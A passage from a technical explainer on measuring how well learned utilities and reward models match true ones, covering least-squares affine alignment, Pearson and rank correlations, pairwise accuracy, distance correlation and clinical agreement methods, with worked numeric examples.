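Another check is to group pairs by the size of their fitted difference and compare predicted with observed win rates. The judges who picked the worse of five options 10% of the time, regardless of the gap, are a good example:

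| Places apart in the ranking | Observed wins for the better option | Average predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 2 | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 90% | 96% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% |

The predictions are too low for close pairs and too high for distant ones, which is the kind of systematic pattern a wrong link function produces. With limited attention, the errors depend on the particular pair and can cancel within a group, so individual pairs are also worth checking.

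*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) turns the comparison of predicted and observed rates into a formal test for any chosen link function. If judges compare every pair of n options k times, the smallest average departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks as 1/√(nk). Detecting a departure half as large therefore takes four times as many comparisons per pair. The test covers only pairs that judges compared.

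When the true utilities are known, the errors left after affine alignment can be plotted against the learned utilities. Random scatter is consistent with sampling noise. In the Cauchy table, however, the errors are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so the relation is curved. Penalties and limits on the size of the utilities can also cause curvature, so the fit is worth repeating with more data and a weaker penalty before the curvature is attributed to the link function.

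For mixed populations, the most direct check is to fit different groups of judges separately, if the data record who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a check for data without that record. Their model learns a mean and a variance for each option's utility, and they calculate r², the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the means. They tried it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model had no information about which question the annotators had answered. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

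This check still needs several overlapping comparisons. If judges only compare A with B, the fitted difference of +0.29 predicts that A wins 57.2% of the time, which matches the observed rate exactly. The choices alone are then not enough to tell that B is better on average.

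## How does least-squares affine alignment work?

Affine alignment means choosing the slope and intercept that bring the learned utilities closest to the true ones before measuring the error. The straight line fitted to the Cauchy example is one case. "Closest" usually means having the smallest average squared error, which is the least-squares criterion.

### Finding the slope and intercept

Write L for an option's learned utility and U for its true utility. We want the a and b that minimize the average of

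(U − a · L − b)².

For any slope a, the best intercept makes the average error zero, because adding a constant removes any error that all options share. So

b = mean(U) − a · mean(L).

With this intercept, the mean squared error is

var(U) − 2a · cov(L, U) + a² · var(L).

Here var is the variance and cov the covariance, which is the average product of the two lists' deviations from their means. As a function of a, this is a parabola with its lowest point at

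a = cov(L, U) / var(L).

In the five-option example, the learned utilities have a mean of 0 and the true ones a mean of 20.

| Option | True | Learned | Product of deviations | Learned, squared | Aligned | True minus aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2.2 | 44 | 4.84 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| B | 10 | −1.0 | 10 | 1.00 | 10.3 | −0.3 |
| C | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 22.9 | −2.9 |
| D | 30 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.00 | 29.7 | 0.3 |
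| E | 40 | 1.9 | 38 | 3.61 | 38.4 | 1.6 |
| Sum | | | 102 | 10.54 | | |

The slope is 102/10.54, or 9.68 points per unit of learned utility, and the intercept is 20. The average size of the errors falls from 20 points to 1.3. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is 1.61 points.

Before alignment, the useless method that gave every option a utility of 20 looked better than the learned list. Alignment also corrects this comparison. The method's estimates don't vary, so no slope can improve them, and its root-mean-square error stays at 14.1 points.

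### The error and the correlation are the same evidence

Putting the best slope into the parabola gives the remaining error:

var(U) − cov(L, U)² / var(L) = var(U) · (1 − r²),

where r is the Pearson correlation, the covariance divided by both standard deviations. So the remaining squared error, as a share of the variance of the true utilities, is exactly 1 − r². In the example, r is 0.994 and r² is 0.987. The true utilities have a variance of 200, and 1.29% of that is 2.58, whose square root is 1.61.

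After least-squares affine alignment, the error on the same options depends only on the correlation and the spread of the true utilities, which was known before any learning took place. A paper that reports a correlation of 0.994 and a small aligned error has therefore reported the same evidence twice. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards from behaviour and report only the correlation, because it doesn't depend on the shift and scale that their data cannot identify. The correlation is enough, though the error is often easier to interpret. For example, even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 44% of the true utilities' standard deviation.

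### Requiring a positive slope

Suppose a method learns the utilities exactly backwards, with 2 for A, 1 for B, and so on down to −2 for E. Least squares gives a slope of −10 and an intercept of 20, with zero error. But anyone who used the learned utilities to choose would always pick the worst option.

The slope therefore has to be constrained to zero or above. When the covariance is negative, the best allowed slope is zero, which gives every option the average true utility. The remaining error is then the full variance of the true utilities, so a reversed list gets no credit. Reporting r² without r does give a reversed list credit, because squaring removes the sign.

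Learned rewards are sometimes reversed in practice. In a driving simulation with 100 recorded decisions per task, Tran and colleagues scored rewards on situations that were missing from a task's own data but appeared in other tasks' data. Two methods that learned each task separately had average correlations of about −0.11 in those situations. An unrestricted fit would reduce squared error by about 1%, which would suggest that the methods had learned almost nothing and hide the negative correlation.

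### Which list to fit to which

We could instead predict the learned utilities from the true ones. The slope is then 102/1,000, or 0.102 units per point, which is equivalent to 9.80 points per unit. We could also multiply the learned utilities by 9.74, which gives both lists the same standard deviation.

All three multipliers depend on the ratio of the standard deviations, SD(U)/SD(L):

| Method | Formula | Five options |
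|---|---|---|
| Predict true from learned | r · SD(U)/SD(L) | 9.68 |
| Match standard deviations | SD(U)/SD(L) | 9.74 |
| Predict learned from true, then invert | SD(U)/(r · SD(L)) | 9.80 |

They are close here because r is close to 1. If r were 0.7, the last would be about twice the first. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) makes the same distinction for test scores. Matching the means and standard deviations is symmetric, so converting a score from one test to the other and back returns the original score, whereas prediction is symmetric only if the correlation is perfect.

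The gap comes from noise. Suppose each learned utility is the true utility divided by the temperature T, plus an error e that is unrelated to the true utility. Then cov(L, U) is var(U)/T, and the slope for predicting true from learned is

a = T · S / (S + var(e)), where S = var(U)/T².

The errors spread out the learned utilities without making them more informative, so the slope falls below T. In the five-option example, T is 10 points and S is 2, so errors with a variance of 0.5 would reduce the slope from 10 to 8. Matching standard deviations would give 8.9. Predicting the learned utilities from the true ones and inverting that slope would give 10, because only the learned utilities contain errors.

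The right direction of regression therefore depends on the purpose. The shrunken slope is correct for estimating an option's true utility from its learned one, because an unusually high learned utility is probably partly due to luck and the true utility is likely to be less extreme. Predicting the learned utilities from the true ones and inverting the slope is better for finding how many points one learned unit is worth.

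The slope also depends on the amount of data. If two studies use the same judges but one collects ten times as many choices, the larger study's learned utilities will have smaller errors and its slope will be closer to T. The difference in slopes wouldn't mean the temperature had changed. A penalty on large utilities, by contrast, raises the slope because it compresses the learned utilities. In the example, all three multipliers are slightly below 10 because chance spread the learned utilities a little too widely.

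### Fitting on some options and testing on others

A straight line always fits two options perfectly. If we fit the line to A and B alone, the slope is 8.33 and both errors are zero, but the root-mean-square error on C, D and E is 3.9 points.

More options reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the two lists are unrelated and normally distributed, the expected value of r² is 1/(n − 1) for n options. This is because each centred list can be treated as an arrow in a space of n − 1 dimensions, since centring uses up one dimension, and r is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The squared cosines between the first arrow and any n − 1 perpendicular directions in that space add up to 1, and one of those directions can be chosen to lie along the second arrow. If the first arrow points in a random direction, the squared cosines are equal on average, so each averages 1/(n − 1).

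For unrelated lists, the expected r² is 0.25 with five options, 0.10 with eleven and 0.01 with 101. Requiring a positive slope halves the expected benefit, because the slope between unrelated lists is negative half the time.

A fairer test is to fit the slope and intercept to some options and measure the error on others. With only five options, we can leave out one at a time, fit the line to the other four and predict the one left out. The root-mean-square error then rises from 1.61 to 2.85 points. The errors are largest for A, C and E. Those for A and E are large because the line has to extend beyond the options used to fit it.

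Testing on held-out options matters more when the fit has more free parameters. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) tests whether a weighted sum of the utilities of several imperfectly aligned AI agents can reproduce a person's utility. It fits non-negative weights by least squares, and this constraint serves the same purpose as requiring a positive slope. The number of agents rises from 1 to 100. Each extra agent can lower but never raise the error on the data used for fitting, even if its utilities are random. The experiment therefore fits the weights on training folds, which are parts of the data reserved for fitting.

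If one slope and intercept must work for new prompts, whole prompts should be held out from fitting. If each prompt has its own intercept, the held-out answers must come from prompts that also supplied answers for fitting, because a new prompt would have no intercept.

### Weights

Ordinary least squares weights every option equally. Weighted least squares can give some options more weight by using weighted means, variances and covariances in the same formulas. The link with r² still holds if the correlation uses the same weights.

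Weights matter little when the true relation is a straight line and the noise is small, but they matter a lot when the relation is curved. In the Cauchy example, the true utilities were 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. With equal weights, the fitted line underestimates the best option's utility by 1.5. With all the weight on the three worst options, the line fits those three to within 0.2 but gives the best option a utility of 3.5 instead of 8.

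The weights should reflect how the learned utility will be used. They can match how often each answer occurs if the utility will score typical answers, but the top answers need more weight than that if it will pick the best of many.

### One fit or one per prompt

Language-model data require a further choice because each prompt can have its own constant and sometimes its own unit. Suppose two poems answer one prompt and two programs answer another. In each pair, the true utilities are 0 and 10. The learned utilities are −0.5 and 0.5 for the poems and 2 and 4 for the programs, because the judges of programs were twice as consistent and the model gave that prompt a higher constant.

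| Constants fitted | Slope | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| One slope and one intercept | 1.30 | 4.48 |
| One slope, with an intercept for each prompt | 6.00 | 1.58 |
| A slope and an intercept for each prompt | 10 and 5 | 0 |

To fit the middle version, centre both lists within each prompt and then calculate one slope from all the centred values.

Which error to use depends on the purpose. If a single threshold will decide which answers to keep, the fit should not remove offsets between prompts, because they do harm. If the utilities will train a model that must trade off one prompt against another, the middle version is suitable, because offsets are harmless but differences in unit are not. Separate slopes and intercepts are suitable only if nobody will ever compare gaps between prompts. They also need more than two answers per prompt, because a line can always fit two correctly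 ordered answers exactly.

### Standardizing and absolute errors

Many researchers standardize instead, subtracting each list's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The average squared difference between the standardized lists is 2(1 − r). This average is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for uncorrelated lists and 4 for a reversed one, so standardizing needs no rule about the sign. Like the least-squares error, this average gives no information beyond r.

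If utilities are weighted sums of known features, we can compare the weights directly. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) multiplies the learned and true weights feature by feature, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both weight vectors. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which doesn't depend on the unit of utility. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change it either, because the weights stay the same. But the measure doesn't account for how much each feature varies. If a feature is the same for nearly all options, an error in its weight hardly changes any choice, yet it affects the cosine as much as it would if the feature varied widely.

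Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, minimized absolute errors instead of squared ones. They tried to recover doctors' goals from their treatment decisions, and tested their method in a simulation of sepsis with a known reward. The reward was a sum of contributions from vital signs such as heart rate and glucose. They shifted each model's average reward to zero and then chose one multiplier a to minimize

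Σ |f(v) − a · g(v)| · c(v).

Here f(v) and g(v) are the true and learned contributions of a value v of a vital sign, such as "low heart rate". The weight c(v) is the number of times v appears in the experts' data. The sum runs over all values of all the vital signs.

The formula does not require the multiplier a to be positive, so a completely reversed reward would fit perfectly. A reversal in only one vital sign still increases the distance, because all the vital signs share the same multiplier. In one version of the simulation, a linear model learned the effect of glucose backwards. Its distance from the true reward was 0.343, compared with 0.195 for a more flexible model. Separate multipliers for each vital sign could have hidden the mistake.

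People often minimise absolute errors to limit the influence of outliers, which works for an unusual true utility but not for an unusual learned one. After centring, the multiplier that fits a single option exactly is its ratio U/L. The multiplier with the smallest total absolute error is the median of these ratios, weighted by the size of each option's learned utility, so an option with an exaggerated learned utility gets a large weight.

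### How test designers link scales

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, have long faced the same problem. In item response theory, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is an S-shaped function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The simplest version is the Bradley-Terry model, with the person competing against the question. Separate analyses of two sets of answers produce estimates on two different scales. *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (Stocking and Lord, 1982) addresses how to put both sets of estimates on one scale. Questions or people that appear in both sets usually provide the link.

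The simplest method is called mean/sigma. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, describe it for two groups of essays that share some writers. The multiplier and constant are

A = SD(reference) / SD(new) and K = mean(reference) − A · mean(new),

where the means and standard deviations are those of the shared writers' estimated abilities in each group. This is the same as matching standard deviations, so noise can distort it too. *On mean-sigma estimators and bias* (2012) shows that these constants are biased, by an amount that depends on the number of shared questions and how precisely their difficulties are known. In a small simulation, the bias was modest compared with the random error.

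Other methods compare predicted probabilities. Haebara's method chooses the constants that bring each shared question's S-shaped curve in one analysis closest to its curve in the other. The Stocking-Lord method adds up the curves of all the shared questions in each analysis and compares the totals. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* compared two analyses of a ten-question health questionnaire. The analyses gave noticeably different scores for most answer totals, but the differences almost disappeared after Stocking-Lord linking.

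We can apply the same idea to utilities by choosing the temperature that brings the win rates predicted from the true utilities closest to those predicted from the learned ones. The next table compares this method with the others, first for the original five options and then with E's learned utility raised from 1.9 to 6.0, which could happen if E won nearly all its comparisons by luck.

| Method | Multiplier, original list | Multiplier, E at 6.0 |
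|---|---|---|
| Least squares, true from learned | 9.68 | 4.65 |
| Match standard deviations | 9.74 | 5.03 |
| Least squares, learned from true, inverted | 9.80 | 5.43 |
| Absolute error, after centring on the mean | 10.00 | 3.86 |
| Match predicted win rates | 9.96 | 7.22 |

The judges' actual temperature was 10. Minimizing absolute error does best on the original list, by luck, and worst on the altered one. Matching win rates is less sensitive to the alteration because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Raising E's learned utility to 6.0 changes its predicted win rate against D from 71% to 99%, and raising it further would make almost no difference. But this method is also insensitive to errors in gaps many times larger than the temperature, and it relies on the logistic curve being right.

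The choice of method also matters with real data. *Equalização das escalas NESSCA e SARA* (2020) linked two rating scales for Machado-Joseph disease, an inherited movement disorder. Four standard methods gave multipliers of 0.98, 1.16, 1.16 and 1.24. Trying more than one method is therefore worthwhile when a conclusion depends on the multiplier.

In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) combine several of these methods to link four quarterly analyses of an online English test, each covering tens of thousands of questions. They first fit the constants with the mean/sigma method, drop the tenth of shared questions that agree worst, and refit, up to five times. Then they use a version of Haebara's method that limits the influence of outliers and gives more weight to questions with more answers. They repeat this last step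 for 200 plausible sets of estimates from each quarter, so that the final results reflect uncertainty about the constants.

Their reason for repeating the fit also applies to learned utilities, since a slope fitted to a few options is uncertain. Dropping the worst-fitting options is reasonable when choosing the constants, but the reported error should include them, since the method may have learned those options badly.

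Jewsbury and colleagues compared the combined result with a single analysis of all the data. For question difficulty, the correlation was 0.998 and the root-mean-square error was 0.129. The two figures are separate evidence because the shift and scale constants came from the shared questions rather than from a fit to the single analysis. A wrong shift or scale would therefore have raised the error without lowering the correlation.

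### When to leave the scale alone

Alignment is a mistake when the comparison is meant to test the unit. Some methods are designed to recover the unit, for example by asking whether each answer passes two known thresholds or how much people would pay for a better answer. Suppose such a method gives the five options 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, so every gap is half its true size. The root-mean-square error is 12.2 points before alignment and zero after it. If the unaligned values were used, a rule to accept anything worth at least 25 points would wrongly reject D and E.

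The unaligned error can be split into three parts. If a is the slope for predicting true from learned,

average of (U − L)² = (mean(U) − mean(L))² + (a − 1)² · var(L) + (1 − r²) · var(U).

The three terms measure the error in the zero, the error in the unit, and the error that no straight line can remove. For the halved estimates they are 100, 50 and 0. For the learned utilities of the five options they are 400, 158.7 and 2.6, so more than 99% of the original squared error came from the zero and the unit. That part is harmless if the method learned only from choices, but it would be a serious failure if the method was meant to report points.

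Noise also affects the middle term because it pulls a below 1 even when the unit is right, so a method with noisy estimates can seem to have the wrong unit. Predicting the learned utilities from the true ones avoids this, as long as the errors are unrelated to the true utilities.

Sometimes only the intercept should be fitted. In a simulation, the researcher knows the temperature and so doesn't need to estimate the slope from the answers. Multiplying the five learned utilities by 10 and fitting only the intercept gives a root-mean-square error of 1.67 points, compared with 1.61 when the slope is fitted too. If a strong penalty had halved all the learned utilities, the fitted slope would have doubled to compensate, leaving the error at 1.61. With the slope fixed at 10, the error would have been 7.0.

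## What can a high correlation hide?

Researchers often report the Pearson correlation between learned and true utilities because it doesn't depend on the zero and unit that choices leave open.

Researchers also report correlations for rewards inferred from behaviour instead of choices. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) inferred rewards from expert demonstrations and reported a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their correlations for four other tasks ranged from 0.99 for balancing a pole to 0.67 for the video game Pong. Tran and colleagues were still using this measure in October 2026. With 128 tasks, their method's correlations in situations missing from a task's own data were 0.88 for driving, 0.78 for a recommender system and 0.53 for navigating a set of rooms.

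The Hopper figure compares total rewards for whole episodes, and these totals can match even when the rewards for individual steps don't. Suppose half the steps in every episode are good ones worth 3 points and half are poor ones worth 1, and a learned reward swaps these values. Every episode's total is still exactly right, so if the episodes vary in length, the correlation between the learned and true totals is 1. But a program trained on the learned reward would take poor steps more often.

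### The best option can be wrong

Suppose 101 options have true utilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. A method learns every utility perfectly, except that it gives the option worth 50 a learned utility of 110. The correlation between learned and true utilities is 0.98, but anyone who picks the option with the highest learned utility gets a true utility of 50 when 100 was available.

If the overrated option is the one worth 0, the correlation is still 0.93, and the choice loses everything there was to gain.

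A correlation averages over all the options, so one mistake has little effect on it, but the choice of the best option depends only on which one has the highest learned utility. Adding options shrinks the mistake's effect on the correlation without reducing the loss. With 1,001 options from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1, the original mistake leaves a correlation of 0.998 and loses the same 50 points.

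One response is to check the highest-scoring answers separately, because overall correlations can miss disagreements among them. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the reward that a language model was trained on to find out whether the model is exploiting flaws in it, reports four measures for this reason. On average, the Pearson correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.885, the rank correlation was 0.865, and the two rewards agreed on 85.8% of pairs. Their top 10% of answers overlapped by 91.1%.

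The overlap is a useful addition, but it isn't enough for someone who wants the single best option. In the example with 101 options, nine of the ten options with the highest learned utilities are among the ten best, an overlap of 90%, but the option that gets picked is the tenth, which is not among the ten best.

### Several prompts in one correlation

Now suppose there are two prompts with three answers each. The table shows the true utilities and two sets of learned ones.

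| | First prompt | Second prompt | Correlation over all six answers | Correlation within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | | |
| Learned, first method | 2, 1, 0 | 12, 11, 10 | 0.95 | −1 |
| Learned, second method | 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | −0.89 | 1 |

The first method would pick the worst answer to each prompt, and the second would pick the best. The first still has the higher pooled correlation because 97% of the variance in true utility lies between the prompts.

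The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of two others:

r = r_between · √(B_U · B_L) + r_within · √((1 − B_U) · (1 − B_L)).

Here B_U and B_L are the shares of the variance in true and learned utilities that come from differences between prompts. r_between is the correlation between the prompts' averages, and r_within is the correlation between what is left after subtracting each prompt's average from both lists. For the first method, both shares are 0.974, so r is 0.974 − 0.026, or about 0.95.

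Real data can look much like this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. GPT-5's scores were grades it gave directly, not utilities fitted to choices, but the arithmetic is the same. The pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

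With these figures, the formula attributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation to agreement within prompts. A judge that agreed equally well with the reference about which prompts had good answers, but couldn't tell which answer to a given prompt was better, would still have a pooled correlation of about 0.41. If it instead matched the reference perfectly within every prompt, its correlation would be only about 0.63.

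The low within-prompt correlation limited how much the judge helped in choosing between answers. Landesberg found that picking the judge's favourite answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would bring. The judge's favourite was the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for a random pick.

Both ways of calculating a within-prompt correlation have drawbacks. Subtracting each prompt's averages and then pooling gives more influence to prompts whose answers differ a lot, and it counts differences in unit between prompts as errors. For the two poems and two programs in the earlier alignment example, this correlation is 0.95, even though both pairs are in the right order and, apart from shift and unit, order is all that can be wrong in a pair. Calculating a separate correlation for each prompt and averaging them avoids the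 problem with units. But with only two answers per prompt, each correlation is either 1 or −1, so the average only measures how often the order is right.

The pooled correlation is still the relevant one if someone will compare scores across prompts, for example by keeping every answer above a threshold. The second method in the table would work very badly for this purpose.

### A curved relation

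Suppose the true utilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and each learned utility is the square of the true one. The learned utilities keep the true order, and their correlation with the true utilities is 0.97. But a true gap from 0 to 0.1 becomes a learned gap of 0.01, and an equal gap from 0.9 to 1 becomes 0.19, which is 19 times as large.

As with the squared utilities of the five options, this can reverse a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

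The correlation was 0.93 in the Cauchy example, where the choice model used the wrong link function. The true gap between the best two options was four times the gap between the worst two, but the learned gap was only about two thirds as large.

The correlation stays high in such cases because a straight line approximates a gentle curve fairly well. *From a glimpse into the key aspects of calibration and correlation*, a review of methods in chemical analysis, explains that the coefficient shows only how close the points lie to the fitted line, and recommends inspecting a scatterplot. With about 100 options, this takes a minute and would reveal both the curve and the overrated option worth 50.

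### Wide ranges and extreme options

A correlation depends on which options are in the test as well as on how well the method learned their utilities. Suppose learned utilities are in the right units but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, unrelated to the true utilities. For the 101 options worth 0 to 100, the correlation will be about 0.95. For the ten best options, worth 91 to 100, it will be about 0.28. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the true utilities of the ten best options hardly vary.

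So a team could test a reward model on answers of every quality, report a correlation of 0.95, and then use the model to choose between good answers, where the correlation is 0.28. Similarly, a method with a correlation of 0.9 on one set of options is not necessarily better than a method with 0.7 on another, because the first set may just have been more varied.

A single extreme option can produce a high correlation on its own. Suppose four answers have true utilities of 11, 11, 9 and 9 and learned utilities of 11, 9, 11 and 9. The correlation is zero. Adding a fifth answer that is gibberish, with a true and learned utility of 0, raises the correlation to 0.95, although this shows only that the method can distinguish gibberish from the other answers.

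Landesberg's data included a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, but the main analysis left these out. A separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers included 500 pairs with a bad answer. The judge got nearly all of these 500 pairs right, and Landesberg warns that they inflate the overall result. Tests of learned utilities often include some obviously bad options as a sensible basic check, but it's better to report the results for them separately.

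### Noise in the reference

All these examples assume that the true utilities are known exactly. If the reference is itself an estimate, even perfect learned utilities won't correlate with it perfectly. Suppose 20% of the variance in the reference is random noise. The highest correlation that the true utilities themselves can be expected to reach is

√(1 − 0.2) = 0.89.

If we know the size of the noise, we can correct for it by dividing the measured correlation by this ceiling. Learned utilities that correlate at 0.76 with the reference would correlate at about 0.85 with the true utilities.

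The correction works only if the errors in the learned utilities are unrelated to the errors in the reference. A method that reproduced the reference exactly, noise included, would have a correlation of 1 with it but only 0.89 with the true utilities. Learned utilities and a reference can share some errors when both come from the same data. For datasets without true utilities, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the whole dataset and treating its output as the truth when testing models trained on parts of it. This is a practical way to compare methods during development, but the reference and the models then share some comparisons, and therefore some of the same sampling error, which could make the models look better than they are.

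Pairwise accuracy also has a ceiling. If the reference is a set of single human choices between options whose utilities differ by one temperature, even the true utilities predict only 73.1% of the choices correctly, so an accuracy of 72% would be close to the maximum.

### Too many pairs

Twenty options make 190 pairs, but the utility differences for those pairs aren't independent observations, because each option appears in 19 pairs. If one option's learned utility is too high, that error affects all 19 of its differences.

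Correlating the utility differences adds no information beyond correlating the utilities. If we list the true and learned differences for every pair, counting each pair in both directions, their correlation is exactly the Pearson correlation of the utilities.

The effect on the confidence interval is large. Suppose the correlation is 0.80. The usual formula for normally distributed data gives a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.92 for 20 independent observations and 0.74 to 0.85 for 190. Someone using the second interval would conclude, without support from the data, that the method is clearly better than one with a correlation of 0.70.

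A better approach is to resample the options. This means drawing 20 at random with replacement, rebuilding the pairs, leaving out pairs that match an option with its own copy, recalculating the measure, and repeating this many times. If the options are answers to prompts, the analyst should resample whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to have related errors. Landesberg did this 1,000 times and found a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for the within-prompt correlation. In a simulation, it is simpler to repeat the whole experiment. Kaufmann and colleagues generated 100 independent datasets and calculated intervals from the variation between them.

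### Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy

Rank measures use only the order of the options. The best known is Spearman's correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the utilities' ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the two lists put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 90% means a tau of 0.8.

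Rank correlations stay the same under any increasing transformation, so curvature doesn't affect them. For example, true utilities and their squares have a rank correlation of 1. Rank correlations also limit the influence of extreme options. Adding gibberish to the four answers raised the Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.95, but raised Spearman's only to 0.56.

Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy ignore how much utility a mistake in order loses. Suppose four options are worth 0, 1, 2 and 100. One method swaps the utilities of the two worst options, and another swaps those of the two best. Both methods have a rank correlation of 0.8 and a pairwise accuracy of 83%. Choosing the option with the highest learned utility loses nothing with the first method and 98 points with the second. The Pearson correlation does distinguish them here, since it is almost exactly 1 for the first and −0.31 for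 the second.

Rank measures can't show whether the spacing is right either, so they are not enough for lotteries or for training with a penalty, where the size of the gaps matters. They can also be high when the top choice is wrong. With the one overrated option among 101, Spearman's correlation is 0.99 and pairwise accuracy is 99%.

Reported accuracy also depends on how a paper counts ties. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 different scores, and gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs. When it scored them differently, it was right 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right, the expected result of breaking ties at random, lowers the accuracy to 55.2%. A paper that leaves out ties could honestly report 67.6%, but anyone using the scores to pick an answer would get closer to 55.2%.

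The scoring format caused part of the problem. When Landesberg asked the same model directly which answer was better in each of the 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the model achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21.1%. Some of this gain depends on the easy pairs with bad answers, and it did not always hold in stricter tests with four answers per prompt. Still, the model could evidently distinguish between answers better than its scores showed.

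### Correlating distances

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure for the opposite purpose. Their Pearson Distance Correlation is meant to show how well a method has learned the sizes of utility differences, regardless of their direction. Draw two options X and X′ independently from the same distribution. The measure is

Corr( |u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)| ),

where u is the true utility, û is the learned one, and the vertical bars mean that the sign of each difference is dropped. Without the bars, this would be the ordinary Pearson correlation again.

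The measure has four properties that Kaufmann and colleagues wanted:

- It doesn't change under a positive affine transformation of either utility.
- It rises as the learned distances come closer to a straight-line relation with the true ones.
- It is 1 if the distances match perfectly up to scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.
- It depends only on the sizes of the differences, so mistakes about which option is better don't affect it if the sizes stay the same.

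They checked these properties with 1,000 simulated items. Reversing the signs of predicted differences left the measure at its maximum, and shuffling their sizes among the pairs lowered it to about zero. Calibration error, a common measure of how far predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones, rose in both cases and also changed when they rescaled the utilities.

They then used it to test ResponseRank, their method for learning from the order of response times. Each simulated dataset had 50 training comparisons between items with 20 attributes, and a randomly generated neural network supplied the true utilities. The table gives averages over 100 datasets.

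| How the choices were made | Distance correlation, Bradley-Terry | Distance correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

Response times improved both distances and order, but they helped less in the drift-diffusion simulation, where they were noisier. When the researchers shuffled the times, ResponseRank's distance correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.27, well below that of the Bradley-Terry fit. So the improvement came from the information in the times, and misleading times make the learned distances worse.

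The last of the four properties means that a method can learn every utility exactly backwards (û = −u) and still have a distance correlation of 1, because all the distances are right. Kaufmann and colleagues intend the measure to supplement ordinal measures and report accuracy beside it. This is essential because distance correlation alone can't distinguish a perfect method from one that always recommends the worst option.

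Order alone can also produce a positive distance correlation, because the gap between the best and worst options must be larger than the gap between any other pair. Suppose the true utilities are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a method learns only their order and spaces them equally, as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its distance correlation is 0.81. Kaufmann and colleagues take the Bradley-Terry fit's score as evidence that it learns something about distances, but some of that information could come from order. The value of zero in the test with 1,000 items came from shuffling the differences pair by pair, and the shuffled differences need not fit any list of utilities. A more demanding baseline would be the score of equally spaced utilities in the learned order, since only a higher score than that would show that the method had learned something about spacing.

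The next table applies the measures to the earlier examples and to a complete reversal.

| Example | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the right order | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 101 options scores 110 instead of 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Two prompts, order reversed within each | 0.95 | 0.54 | 60% | 0.92 |
| Two prompts, order right within each, offsets wrong | −0.89 | −0.54 | 40% | 0.78 |
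| Learned utility is the square of the true one | 0.97 | 1 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Every utility reversed | −1 | −1 | 0% | 1 |

For the two prompts, even pairwise accuracy is higher for the wrong method if it includes pairs of answers to different prompts. If it includes only pairs within a prompt, it is 0% for the first method and 100% for the second. No measure in the table shows the first mistake clearly, because they all average over options or pairs.

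### Correlation and agreement

In medicine, the standard objection to correlation is that two measurements can correlate highly without agreeing. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), by the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, considers whether a new measuring technique agrees with an established one well enough to replace it, and calls correlation misleading for this purpose. A new blood-pressure monitor that always reads 20 points too high can correlate perfectly with the old one, but doctors who relied on it would treat some healthy people for high blood pressure.

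In place of correlation, Bland and Altman (1992), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recommend the mean and standard deviation of the differences between the two methods. These give the limits of agreement:

mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences.

About 95% of differences should fall within these limits if they are roughly normally distributed and their mean and spread are constant across the range. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of the studies it covered used this method.

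Another option is the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989. In the notation used for alignment, it is

2 · cov(L, U) / (var(L) + var(U) + (mean(L) − mean(U))²).

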